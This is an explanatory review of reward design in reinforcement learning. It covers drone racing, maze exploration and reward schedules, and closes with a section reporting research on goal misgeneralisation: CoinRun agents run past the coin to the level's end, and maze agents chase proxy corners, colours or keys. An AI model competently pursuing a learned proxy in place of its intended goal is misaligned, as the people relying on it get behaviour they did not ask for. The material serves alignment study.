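They call this a sparse reward, but it is less sparse than a reward given only for winning. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads throughout a three-lap race earns 3 × (6 × 10 + 50) = 330 before penalties. A drone that trails throughout still earns 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, so it can learn to fly the course before it ever leads. The rotation penalty applies at almost every step but gives no information about where the gates are.

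The researchers used PPO or a multi-agent version of it to train policies in four set-ups, which paired either the dense or the sparse reward with flying either alone or against an opponent. The dense competitive set-up also rewarded a drone for gaining on a nearby opponent. In both competitive set-ups, two drones learned at the same time, and the researchers kept whichever earned more reward.

The experiments used two tracks. The lemniscate track is a figure of eight with five gates, one of which the drone crosses twice per lap. The complex track has six gates and includes a split-S, a descending half-loop through two of them. Each track also has a version with obstacles that force the drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it. On these versions, the policies received the drone's position instead of observations of the obstacles, and had to learn from experience which places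 to avoid.

### Why a progress reward resists a detour

The two solo policies flew 50 simulated three-lap runs on each version of the track. These are the shares of runs they completed, with average lap times:

| Track | Dense reward, alone | Sparse reward, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 100% (4.76 s) | 100% (5.29 s) |
| Complex | 98% (5.68 s) | 94% (6.42 s) |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | 0% | 98% (5.72 s) |
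| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% (10.08 s) |

Without obstacles, the dense reward produced laps 10% to 12% shorter. With obstacles, its policies never finished a lap. The sparse-reward policy completed a few laps of the complex track with obstacles, but never three in a row. Because the policies were flying tracks they had trained on, these results measure learning rather than transfer.

A detour is hard to learn from a progress reward because it can take the drone farther from the next gate. Suppose the gate is 4 metres ahead and the drone has to fly 3 metres sideways to get past an obstacle. It is then 5 metres from the gate, so with a reward of 1 per metre of progress, the sidestep earns −1. A small movement earns a positive reward only if the drone is heading within 90 degrees of the direction to the gate, and a detour may have to start outside that range.

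But the final 5 metres earn 5, so the whole detour earns 4, as much as the direct route would earn without the obstacle. The intermediate distances cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the progress reward is potential-based between one gate and the next, with Φ equal to minus the distance. With discounting, it equals the potential-based term minus (1 − γ) times the new distance. With γ = 0.99, a drone 5 metres from the gate receives an extra penalty of 0.05 per step, which encourages it to reach the gate sooner.

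This penalty is usually too small to make a detour a bad choice, since a drone that never gets past the obstacle also misses the reward for every later gate. The drone is more likely to have trouble learning the detour, as the docking robot did when it was stuck behind a wall. Turning slightly aside loses some reward and may still end in a crash, so small changes to the policy make it worse until the drone gets all the way round. Under the sparse reward, a sidestep only takes time and adds a small rotation penalty.

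Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that progress rewards are too restrictive for such tracks, but other teams have used them to train drones to fly around obstacles. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, combined a progress reward with a term for keeping clear of obstacles, a bonus for each gate and a penalty for crashing. They had to balance these terms because the frame of a gate is also an obstacle, and an overly cautious drone would fly around the gate instead of through it. They began training at low speed on an empty track, then added obstacles, and finally added more and removed a penalty on speed. In real flights at up to 8 m/s on three tracks, the drones succeeded in every trial.

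These drones had a depth camera and could see the obstacles, so the task differed from the one on which the dense reward failed. The obstacles were also random and did not necessarily force the drone to move away from a gate. Still, the result shows that a policy trained partly on a progress reward can avoid obstacles. Sun and colleagues report that training on the full task from the start led to local optima, which supports the view that the problem is in learning.

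Another solution is to measure progress along a route that already avoids the obstacles. *Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2022) combined path planning with reinforcement learning to do this. In the example above, the planned route is 8 metres long, so the sidestep would earn 3 instead of losing 1. According to *Flymation* (2023), which summarises the method, a policy trained this way flew in the real world at up to 42 km/h without further training. Pasumarti and colleagues object that a route planned in advance would not work with moving obstacles.

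### An opponent in place of shaping

A drone that trains alone with the sparse reward gains little from flying faster, because a slow lap earns as much as a fast one apart from discounting. Against an opponent, arriving second at a gate earns 5 instead of 10, and trailing at the end of a lap forfeits the bonus of 50. Since both drones are learning, the speed needed to lead rises as they improve. Competition can therefore encourage fast flying without a reward for speed or progress.

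The sparse competitive policy won 91% of its simulated races on average across all opponents and track versions. It beat the dense solo policy in all 50 races on the plain lemniscate track and in 42 of 50 on the plain complex track. It could also fly the tracks with obstacles. The sparse solo policy, trained with the same reward but without an opponent, failed on the complex track with obstacles, which is good evidence that the opponent helped with learning.

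Competition did not help policies trained with the dense reward in the same way. The dense competitive policy often did worse than the dense solo policy and still failed on tracks with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that the rewards for progress and overtaking were hard to balance.

The sparse competitive policy also slowed down when its opponent was out of the race, averaging 5.3 m/s on the complex track after the opponent had crashed, compared with 5.9 m/s against an active opponent. Slowing down made sense because the policy would then earn the full reward of 10 at every remaining gate, and the main danger was that it would crash too. A policy trained only for progress doesn't have this reason to slow down.

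### What happened in real flight

The researchers ran the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions and speeds of both drones. The main test of transfer compared the dense solo policy with the sparse competitive one, using the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. On the lemniscate track, average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 m/s for the dense solo policy and 0.43 m/s for the sparse competitive policy.

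Neither policy crashed in the simulated comparison. In real flight, the sparse competitive policy had rates of crashes and collisions per attempted lap that Pasumarti and colleagues describe as "substantially lower". Each comparison was three races of three laps, so a policy attempted at most nine laps on each track layout, and one extra crash would raise its crash rate by at least 11 percentage points. The sparse competitive policy was the only one to complete the real lemniscate track with obstacles. That result provides little evidence about how well the dense solo policy transfers, because the dense solo policy could not complete the same track in simulation.

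All four policies then raced one another on the real lemniscate track, with three races per pairing. The sparse competitive policy did better than the dense solo policy in their head-to-head races, but their average win rates were equal because the sparse competitive policy drew all three races against the dense competitive policy. That opponent had transferred badly and flew in ways that the sparse competitive policy had not encountered in training. In two of the draws, the sparse competitive policy crashed with a clear lead, and in the third it crashed as both drones rushed for the central gate at the start. On the complex track, the sparse competitive policy won two of three races against the dense solo policy, and the third was a draw after a collision.

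Three races are too few to rank two policies with confidence. If the policies were equally good and no race ended in a draw, a given one would still win all three 12.5% of the time. The speed comparison is also complicated because it comes from races in which the sparse competitive policy could react to its opponent. On the complex track, it slowed by 0.6 m/s after an opponent's crash, which is more than the 0.33 m/s difference between the two speed gaps. If opponents crashed more often in reality, this reaction would have widened the competitive policy's gap, so the gap may overstate how much real physics affected the policy.

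A more basic limitation is that the two policies differed in both reward and competition. The sparse reward may have produced behaviour that tolerates errors in the simulator. Alternatively, the opponent may have forced the drone into a wider range of positions and speeds, giving it more practice recovering from disturbances. Pasumarti and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind but did not test it. The dense competitive policy's poor real flights suggest that an opponent alone is not enough, but that policy also had an extra reward for overtaking and was already weak in simulation. Measuring the speed gap and crash rate of all four policies over several seeds would help separate the effects of reward and competition.

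### Progress rewards in other real drones

Progress rewards had already produced successful real flights. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) used a progress reward to train a policy in simulation, then flew it on a real drone without fine-tuning. Its success rate was 85%. On a more powerful drone, a policy of the same kind completed all 15 of its laps and reached 108 km/h.

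Song and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of the reward's effect on transfer. They trained two policies with the same learning algorithm and without domain randomisation, rewarding one for progress toward the gates and the other for following a precomputed trajectory, which specifies where the drone should be at each moment. Both flew well in the training simulator, but in a more realistic simulator the trajectory policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

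A likely reason is that a drone following a timed trajectory loses reward for falling behind, even if the real physics make it impossible to keep up. The drone can then cut a corner and hit a gate while trying to catch up. The progress policy had no schedule and left more room between the drone and the gate edges. Both rewards were dense, so density cannot explain the difference. The result supports a link between the behaviour a reward favours and how well the policy transfers, although this comparison tested transfer only from one simulator to another.

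In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used a progress reward to train Swift, a drone that relied on its own camera and motion sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. The researchers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the data to correct the simulator, and fine-tuned the policy in the corrected version, instead of randomising the drone's physics. Swift's success shows that a policy trained with a progress reward can work in reality, but the transfer was not zero-shot because the fine-tuning relied on real flight data.

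Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying more slowly than the human. Swift could not observe its opponent, so it could not avoid the opponent or fly more cautiously when it had a safe lead. This supports training with opponents, but it does not show that the progress reward itself transfers badly. *MonoRace* (2026) used a progress reward with domain randomisation for a competition-winning drone. Its reward capped the progress counted at each step to encourage safer flying in the slower policies.

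*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up to the competitive experiment, kept the progress reward and added opponents. It trained a policy in simulated four-drone races, with domain randomisation and a model of the air that each drone pushes down onto others. The leader earned only 0.01 per step for its rank and the last drone earned 0.0025, while a drone flying straight at a gate at 15 m/s would earn about 0.3 per step for progress at the 50 Hz control rate. A separate penalty discouraged flying too close to opponents.

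The policy flew real drones without further training. It completed all 13 solo trials and every race among two or three autonomous drones. In four-drone races, its drones completed 91% of the race distance on average. It finished all five one-on-one races against a former Swiss champion, who completed 53% of the distance on average. A policy trained with a dense reward against opponents can therefore transfer well, although the one trained by Pasumarti and colleagues did not. But Geles and colleagues did not train a sparse-reward policy for comparison, so their experiment does not show which reward transfers better.

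A result from another set-up helps explain the crashes against an unfamiliar opponent. Four drones learned together, as the two drones had in the sparse competitive set-up, and avoided one another almost perfectly because each had learned a different line through the course. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself in simulation, average race completion fell to about 60%. Partners that learn together in cooperative games can become dependent on each other in a similar way.

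Geles and colleagues reduced this dependence by varying the opponents. They drew opponents from earlier versions of the learning policy three quarters of the time, and otherwise from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including four that had trained alone and ignored other drones. In simulated races against copies of itself, the resulting policy completed about 90% of the distance with four drones and 56% with eight, though it had trained with only four. In 64,000 simulated races against mixed opponents, it had the highest completion rate of the methods tested, and its average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than that of policies trained alone.

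## Mazes and navigation games: changing the reward during training

Racing against opponents gave the drones a wider range of experience than flying alone. In mazes, researchers have tried to do the same for agents by changing the reward. They hypothesize that a trail of dense rewards teaches an agent one path to the goal, while a sparse reward makes it search more of the maze, which helps if the layout later changes.

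Suppose the docking robot works in a building where a north corridor and a longer south corridor both lead to the dock. If the robot gets small rewards along the north corridor, it may learn to follow them without ever entering the south one. A robot rewarded only at the dock will probably wander through both corridors before it first docks. If someone then blocks the north corridor, this robot has at least some experience of the south one.

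Whether that experience helps depends on how the robot chooses its actions. A robot that plans with a map, or that continues to learn, can use what it knows about the south corridor. A robot with a frozen policy and no map can only take the actions it learned for each observation, and training under either reward eventually favours the shorter corridor. The robot trained with the sparse reward may therefore also walk up to the barrier.

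### Children in a maze

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, proposed testing the hypothesis on both children and learning agents. They used DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment for training agents, and built a controller that gave children the same four actions an agent would have. They published the study while still collecting data. It contains no results from reinforcement learning agents, so its claims about how such agents would behave in these mazes are predictions.

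The experiment on rewards was planned for 60 children aged 4 to 6. Each child played two mazes, with three phases in each:

| Phase | Dense condition | Sparse condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trail of apples leads to the goal | The child explores without apples |
| 2 | The apples are gone and the goal is in the same place | The child looks for the goal |
| 3 | A barrier blocks the main route to the goal | A barrier blocks the main route to the goal |

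The paper describes the sparse condition in two ways. In the main text, the sparse group's maze contains a goal in phase 1, and another group of children explores a maze without one. The appendix describes only two groups, and the sparse group's first maze has no goal. Under the appendix's description, the experiment compares a trail of rewards with free exploration, which is not quite the same as comparing dense and sparse rewards.

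Kosoy and colleagues predicted that both children and agents in the dense condition would follow the trail, find the goal faster in phase 2 and take longer to find it in phase 3. They thought some agents might never find it once the barrier was in place. In the preliminary data, children explored less in the dense condition, as predicted, but did no worse in phase 3. The phase 3 result surprised the researchers, who had no explanation for it. They gave no figures for either result.

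A second experiment, with children aged 4 and 5, measured exploration more directly. The children first explored a maze freely, then searched for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout. The children who explored least saw about 22% of the first maze and later took 95 steps on average to find the gummy. A middle group saw 44% and took 89 steps, and those who explored most saw up to 71% and took 66. In a third part, the experimenters blocked the most direct route, and the amount of earlier exploration no longer correlated with the number of steps, although the hypothesis predicts that exploration should matter most when the maze changes. The children also chose how much to explore, so even the difference in the unchanged maze may partly reflect skill with the controller.

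### Starting sparse and adding a dense reward

A designer who wants both wide exploration and fast learning can change the reward partway through training. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, compared this approach to the way toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They trained agents with a sparse reward, then added potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential was

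Φ(s) = D − (distance from s to the goal)

where D is the largest distance between any two states. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, extended the work to mazes built in Minecraft.

Both studies compared this schedule with a sparse reward throughout, a dense reward throughout, and a switch from dense to sparse. They tried three switch times per task, which ranged from 4% to 40% of the way through training. One task was to move a simulated UR5 arm to a random target. In the Minecraft cross maze, the agent saw first-person images and had to find a goal in one of three places. In the playroom maze, it had to find a randomly placed goal in a cluttered room. These are the average performance scores, using the best switch time for each schedule:

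| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense | Dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 arm | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Cross maze, goal 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The comparison favours the schedules because each one is represented by the best of three switch times, while each fixed reward had only one version. On the arm, the other two sparse-to-dense runs scored 65.5 and 65.7, almost the same as the dense reward alone, so the 30-point gain depended on when the reward was switched. The playroom result is more robust, since all three switch times beat both fixed rewards.

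Timing mattered even more in a ViZDoom task, based on the shooter game *Doom*, where the agent had to find one of four objects in random positions. The success rate was 57% with an early switch, 78% with a later one, and 0% with either the latest switch or the full dense reward from the start. In a warehouse task, the dense reward alone did about as well as the best schedule on two of three levels. Park and colleagues have no automatic method for choosing when to switch.

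The sparse reward alone never produced a success, so it is unclear why a sparse phase would help the arm. The arm may have moved more or less at random during this phase. The researchers trained it with SAC, whose entropy bonus would have had a large influence while there was no success to learn from. The algorithm would then have had varied experience to learn from when the dense reward arrived. In the four-object task, encouraging more random actions before the switch also improved the result. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from early random exploration, and a first phase with no task reward might work as well.

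The low scores for dense-to-sparse training are weak evidence against that order. In the arm experiment, the switch came after 1,000 to 3,000 of 25,000 episodes, probably before the policy could reach targets reliably, so it then had the same problem as an agent trained with the sparse reward from the start.

### Did the policies transfer?

Two of these tasks included test conditions that were absent from training. In the main ViZDoom task, the agent started in the corner of a square room and had to reach the correct object out of two. It trained in rooms with three wall textures and was also tested in rooms with three new ones. The sparse-to-dense agents learned fastest and performed best in both sets of rooms, according to learning curves published without exact figures.

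This test used new images in a room of the same shape, so it did not test transfer to new layouts. The dense reward was a single bonus of 5 for coming within 100 units of the correct object in a room 700 units wide, which gave the agent little guidance on the way there. Such a bonus is potential-based only if the agent loses it on leaving the area, and Park and colleagues describe no such deduction.

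The cross maze is a closer test of the hypothesis. The agents trained on two of the three goals and were tested on all three. A curtain in the centre hid the corridors from view. The sparse-to-dense agents scored best for every goal, but the scores do not separate goals used in training from held-out ones, so they cannot be used to calculate retention. The schedule may only have made the agents better at searching this maze, as the distilled driving policy was better on its training routes. It may not have reduced how much performance they lost when the goal moved.

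The agents' paths support part of the hypothesis. In the playroom, agents trained with the sparse or sparse-to-dense reward took more varied routes than agents trained only with the dense reward. But the researchers did not block a familiar route or test the agents in a new maze.

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a game better suited to such a test. The agent climbs a tower of computer-generated floors, each with a different room layout. In the sparse mode it receives a reward of 1 for completing a floor, and in the dense mode it also receives 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. The recommended test uses 100 towers for training and five new ones for evaluation, with an optional change of visual style. Training one agent in each mode and running both on the new towers would show how the reward affects transfer to new layouts.

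Even that would compare two fairly sparse rewards. In a forum thread titled *Let's talk sparse / dense rewards*, one of the game's designers said that the dense mode still gives rewards infrequently, and that the team had found no meaningful way to make it denser without constraining the agent's behaviour too much.

### Flat minima

Park and colleagues also argue that switching from sparse to dense rewards leads to flatter minima of the training loss, and that these help policies generalise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, which for these policies is low when the chosen actions have high estimated returns. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which small changes no longer reduce the loss, and it is flat if the loss stays low when the weights shift a little. In supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples, researchers have linked flat minima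 to better performance on new data.

They measured sharpness at the end of training as

max L(θ + ε) − L(θ), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.02

where θ is the set of weights, L is the policy loss and ε is a small change to the weights. Trying every possible change would be impractical, so they estimated the worst one by taking a step of length 0.02 in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For such a short step, the increase is roughly 0.02 times the slope of the loss. The estimate can therefore depend on how close training came to a minimum, as well as on the minimum's width.

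These are the average sharpness values with their standard deviations, using the best-performing switch time:

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8.97 ± 2.83 | 8.71 ± 4.43 | 7.46 ± 3.37 |
| Cart and pole | 0.08 ± 0.57 | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.15 |
| UR5 arm | 0.09 ± 0.52 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |

The differences on the first two tasks are small compared with the variation between runs. On the arm, the flattest policy never reached the target. Park and colleagues attribute its low sharpness to a lack of useful updates. That explanation is reasonable, but it means flatness can be a sign that a policy has learned nothing. The three dense-to-sparse policies for the arm also scored zero and were flatter than the best policy, with sharpness between 0.47 and 0.56. On the cart-and-pole task, two sparse-to-dense schedules had the same sharpness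 of 0.01 but scored 14.6 and 5.3.

The earlier study also measured the depth of the dips in the loss at five points after the switch. For the arm, the sparse-to-dense schedule had the deepest dips at the fourth point, at 0.095, and the shallowest at the fifth, at 0.033 against 0.046 to 0.058 for the alternatives. Park and colleagues relate this drop to the schedule's better performance at that stage, but a single final measurement in such an uneven series is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

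Even a reliable difference in sharpness would be weak evidence of transfer. Moving a frozen policy to a new maze changes its observations rather than its weights, so a policy that tolerates small weight changes could still fail the first time it sees a barrier. The loss is also computed from experience collected in the source environment, which may contain nothing like the situations in the target. Two networks that behave identically can also differ in sharpness. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output the same but changes how much a weight shift of 0.02 affects the loss.

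A direct test would measure both sharpness and performance in the target environment for the same policies. The researchers measured sharpness only for the lander, cart and arm policies, not for the ViZDoom or Minecraft policies that were tested with new walls and goals.

### Starting dense and finishing sparse

*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) proposes the opposite order for a robot arm, training it with a dense reward until it has a reasonably good policy and then switching to a sparse one. The argument is that a dense reward is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. If a camera places an object 3 cm too far to the left, a distance reward will teach the arm to aim 3 cm to the left. A sparse reward based on whether the arm has actually grasped the object would not have this error, but an untrained arm would rarely earn it, so the dense phase comes first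 to make successes common enough for the sparse phase to work.

*D2SR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also moves from a dense to a sparse reward, and combines this with network resetting, which replaces some or all of a network's trained weights with new random ones. Resetting can help because a policy trained on a biased reward may be slow to change its learned behaviour. If the algorithm stores its experience, the new network can still learn from earlier successes without carrying over the old network's behaviour. The teacher and student in the driving study also went from a dense reward to a sparse one.

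A sparse-to-dense schedule may keep the agent from settling on one path too early, but it leaves errors in the dense reward in place. A dense-to-sparse schedule removes those errors at the end, though there is less to correct if the dense reward is truly potential-based. A fair comparison would let the dense-first agent succeed regularly before the switch. The experiments on the UR5 arm probably switched too early for that.

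### When earlier training slows new learning

So far, the reward has changed while the task stayed the same. When a policy is fine-tuned in a new environment, it can learn more slowly than one trained from scratch, even if it worked well in the source environment. In *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured this in a grid world with both sparse and dense rewards.

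The grid had four connected rooms. In the source task, the agent could walk freely to a goal. In the target task, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to pick up a key to open it. The agent received the sparse reward only at the goal. The dense reward added a penalty whenever the agent left the best path to the goal, or to the key if the agent did not yet have it.

The researchers trained agents with PPO and compared a new network with three ways of reusing the old one. They copied either all its layers or only its input layers, which process the observation, and in one version they also froze the copied input layers. These are the average returns over ten seeds:

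| Reward and training steps | From scratch | Input layers copied | Input layers copied and frozen | All layers copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 125,000 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Sparse, 250,000 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Sparse, 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Dense, 125,000 | −0.04 | −0.52 | −0.59 | −0.71 |
| Dense, 250,000 | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| Dense, 500,000 | 0.63 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.35 |

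The two rewards have different scales, so returns are best compared within each row. After 125,000 steps with the sparse reward, copying the input layers gave a slightly higher return than starting from scratch (0.27 against 0.21), but with the dense reward it gave a much lower one (−0.52 against −0.04). Taken alone, these results would suggest that sparse-reward training produces more reusable features.

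The results of copying the whole network complicate that conclusion. With the sparse reward, the copied policy had barely improved by the end of training and scored 0.06, compared with 0.53 for a policy trained from scratch. With the dense reward, it started badly but recovered to 0.35, compared with 0.63 from scratch. A likely reason is that the dense penalty immediately directed the agent toward the key, whereas under the sparse reward the agent could keep walking to the locked door without receiving any information about what to do instead.

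An old policy can be worse than a random one in this situation because it rarely takes the actions that the new task requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new policy picks up the key on 1 in 5 opportunities and uses it on the door on 1 in 5. It does both at the first opportunity 4% of the time. If the old policy takes each action only 1 time in 100, because neither was useful in the source task, it does both 0.01% of the time, so the agent has far fewer successes to learn from. The old network's features can also hinder learning. A network trained without keys or doors did not have to distinguish them from other objects, and freezing its input layers prevents it from learning to do so.

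The table cannot show whether the source reward or the target reward caused the difference, because each agent appears to have trained with the same type of reward in both tasks. The dense reward could have produced less useful features in the source task or made those features harder to adapt in the target task. Training agents on all four combinations of source and target reward would separate these effects.

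The old policy still contained useful knowledge, and Campbell and colleagues developed a method that uses it as a teacher to suggest actions to a student with a new network. The student follows a suggestion only if the teacher's expected return from the current state is similar in the source and target tasks, and suggestions become less frequent over time. In an example episode, the student ignored the teacher's advice to walk to the locked door while it still lacked the key, then followed the teacher's directions to the goal after passing the door. After 500,000 steps, the student's return was 0.95 with the sparse reward and 0.88 with the dense one, both well above the returns from training from scratch. The method also worked when the teacher and student had different types of reward, though less well. A student that followed the teacher at every step never learned a useful policy.

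## A coin at the end of the level: when a correct sparse reward still teaches the wrong goal

The grid-world agent that kept walking to a locked door had the right goal but an outdated way of reaching it. A trained agent can also keep its skills in a new environment and use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The reward in their main example was sparse and correct, so a misleading dense term cannot explain the failure.

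### Running past the coin

The example uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Cobbe et al. (2019) designed it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin gives a reward. Cobbe et al. found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfit substantially. But the coin was at the far right in the test levels too, so the test could not distinguish an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to run right.

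Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then ran the policies, without further training, in levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

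An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so seeing the coin probably had some effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten seeds. They found almost no effect, as their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

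Reaching the coin by accident can make transfer look much better than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) at the company Aligned AI trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the agent had kept much of its ability to find coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that even the 3.6-point difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

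### Losing a skill or using it for something else

A policy can score badly in a new environment because it no longer does anything useful, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalisation. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy still acts competently but appears to maximise a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded path τ. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that a fixed rule d, which they call a device, was turning observations into actions:

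p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight given to each reward or rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, averaged over its paths, p_agent is greater than p_device.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower numbers mean a better fit, so these paths looked goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, the numbers were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the device explanation. The calculation is impractical in a game as large as CoinRun, so the researchers had to judge the goal there from behaviour. Shah and colleagues also require the policy to still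 be capable of the intended task. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

A competent policy with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a partner that showed it the correct order during training. The agent got stuck when they turned its images upside down. With a partner that used a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and scored far below a random policy.

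### Corners and colours

Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in mazes. They trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, neither of which had a special position. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This was the wrong choice if the designer wanted lines, but nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

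The preference for colour was fragile. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images for the network had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this difference and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others the gem.

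Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow by combining red and green, which the network receives as separate channels. An agent can find a yellow line using either channel alone. If it learned to use red, it has trouble seeing a green line and goes to the yellow gem. If it learned to use green, it can see both objects. All 100 agents trained with the same reward, so their different choices cannot be due to the reward.

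In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Object scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

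Of these agents, 96 had trained on one goal object and then on another. After the second stage, they often still favoured features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's other feature. A correct later reward can therefore leave part of an earlier goal in place.

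### Why shaping the coin reward would not have helped

In CoinRun's training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same moves, so they earn the same return under any reward function. The same was true of heading for the dock and heading for the green lamp above it in the earlier example.

Potential-based shaping does not change this. Two agents trained from the same seed, one with a potential based on distance to the coin and the other with a potential based on distance to the end of the level, would learn identical policies.

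In a level with the coin away from the end, the original sparse reward is enough to distinguish a policy that goes to the coin from one that jumps over it and runs to the end. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and lies 20 steps from the start, and γ = 0.999. The discounted return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, for the first policy and 0 for the second.

Density may still affect which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal because they depend on simpler features or are denser. Their best example of a denser proxy is a maze where the agent collects keys and spends them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the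 keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

The agent never received a reward for a key, so the density of this proxy must have worked indirectly. One likely route is through the critic, a network that PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate the return from each state. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, PPO judges actions by adding up terms of the form

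R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the critic's estimate. This has the same form as potential-based shaping with V as the potential. If picking up a key usually leads to opening a chest, V rises when the agent gets a key, and the policy receives encouragement at that moment. The policy can therefore learn from a dense signal even when the reward is sparse, and that signal depends on what the critic has learned to associate with reward.

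In CoinRun, the critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level instead of the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The policy had learned something slightly different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

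These results do not show that density is a cause, because no experiment made a proxy denser while keeping everything else the same. Density also cannot explain the preference for colour over shape, since reaching a yellow object is no more frequent than reaching a line. There is better evidence that ease of detection matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a mouse to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. The mouse's observation was a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. When the researchers marked the dish in several grids instead of one, without changing the reward, ordinary training became much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish instead of the cheese.

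### Varying the right thing during training

The most direct remedy is to include levels where the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that more random coins helped further. A small share may be enough because the other 98% of levels reward going to the coin just as much as going to the end, so they don't counteract the change.

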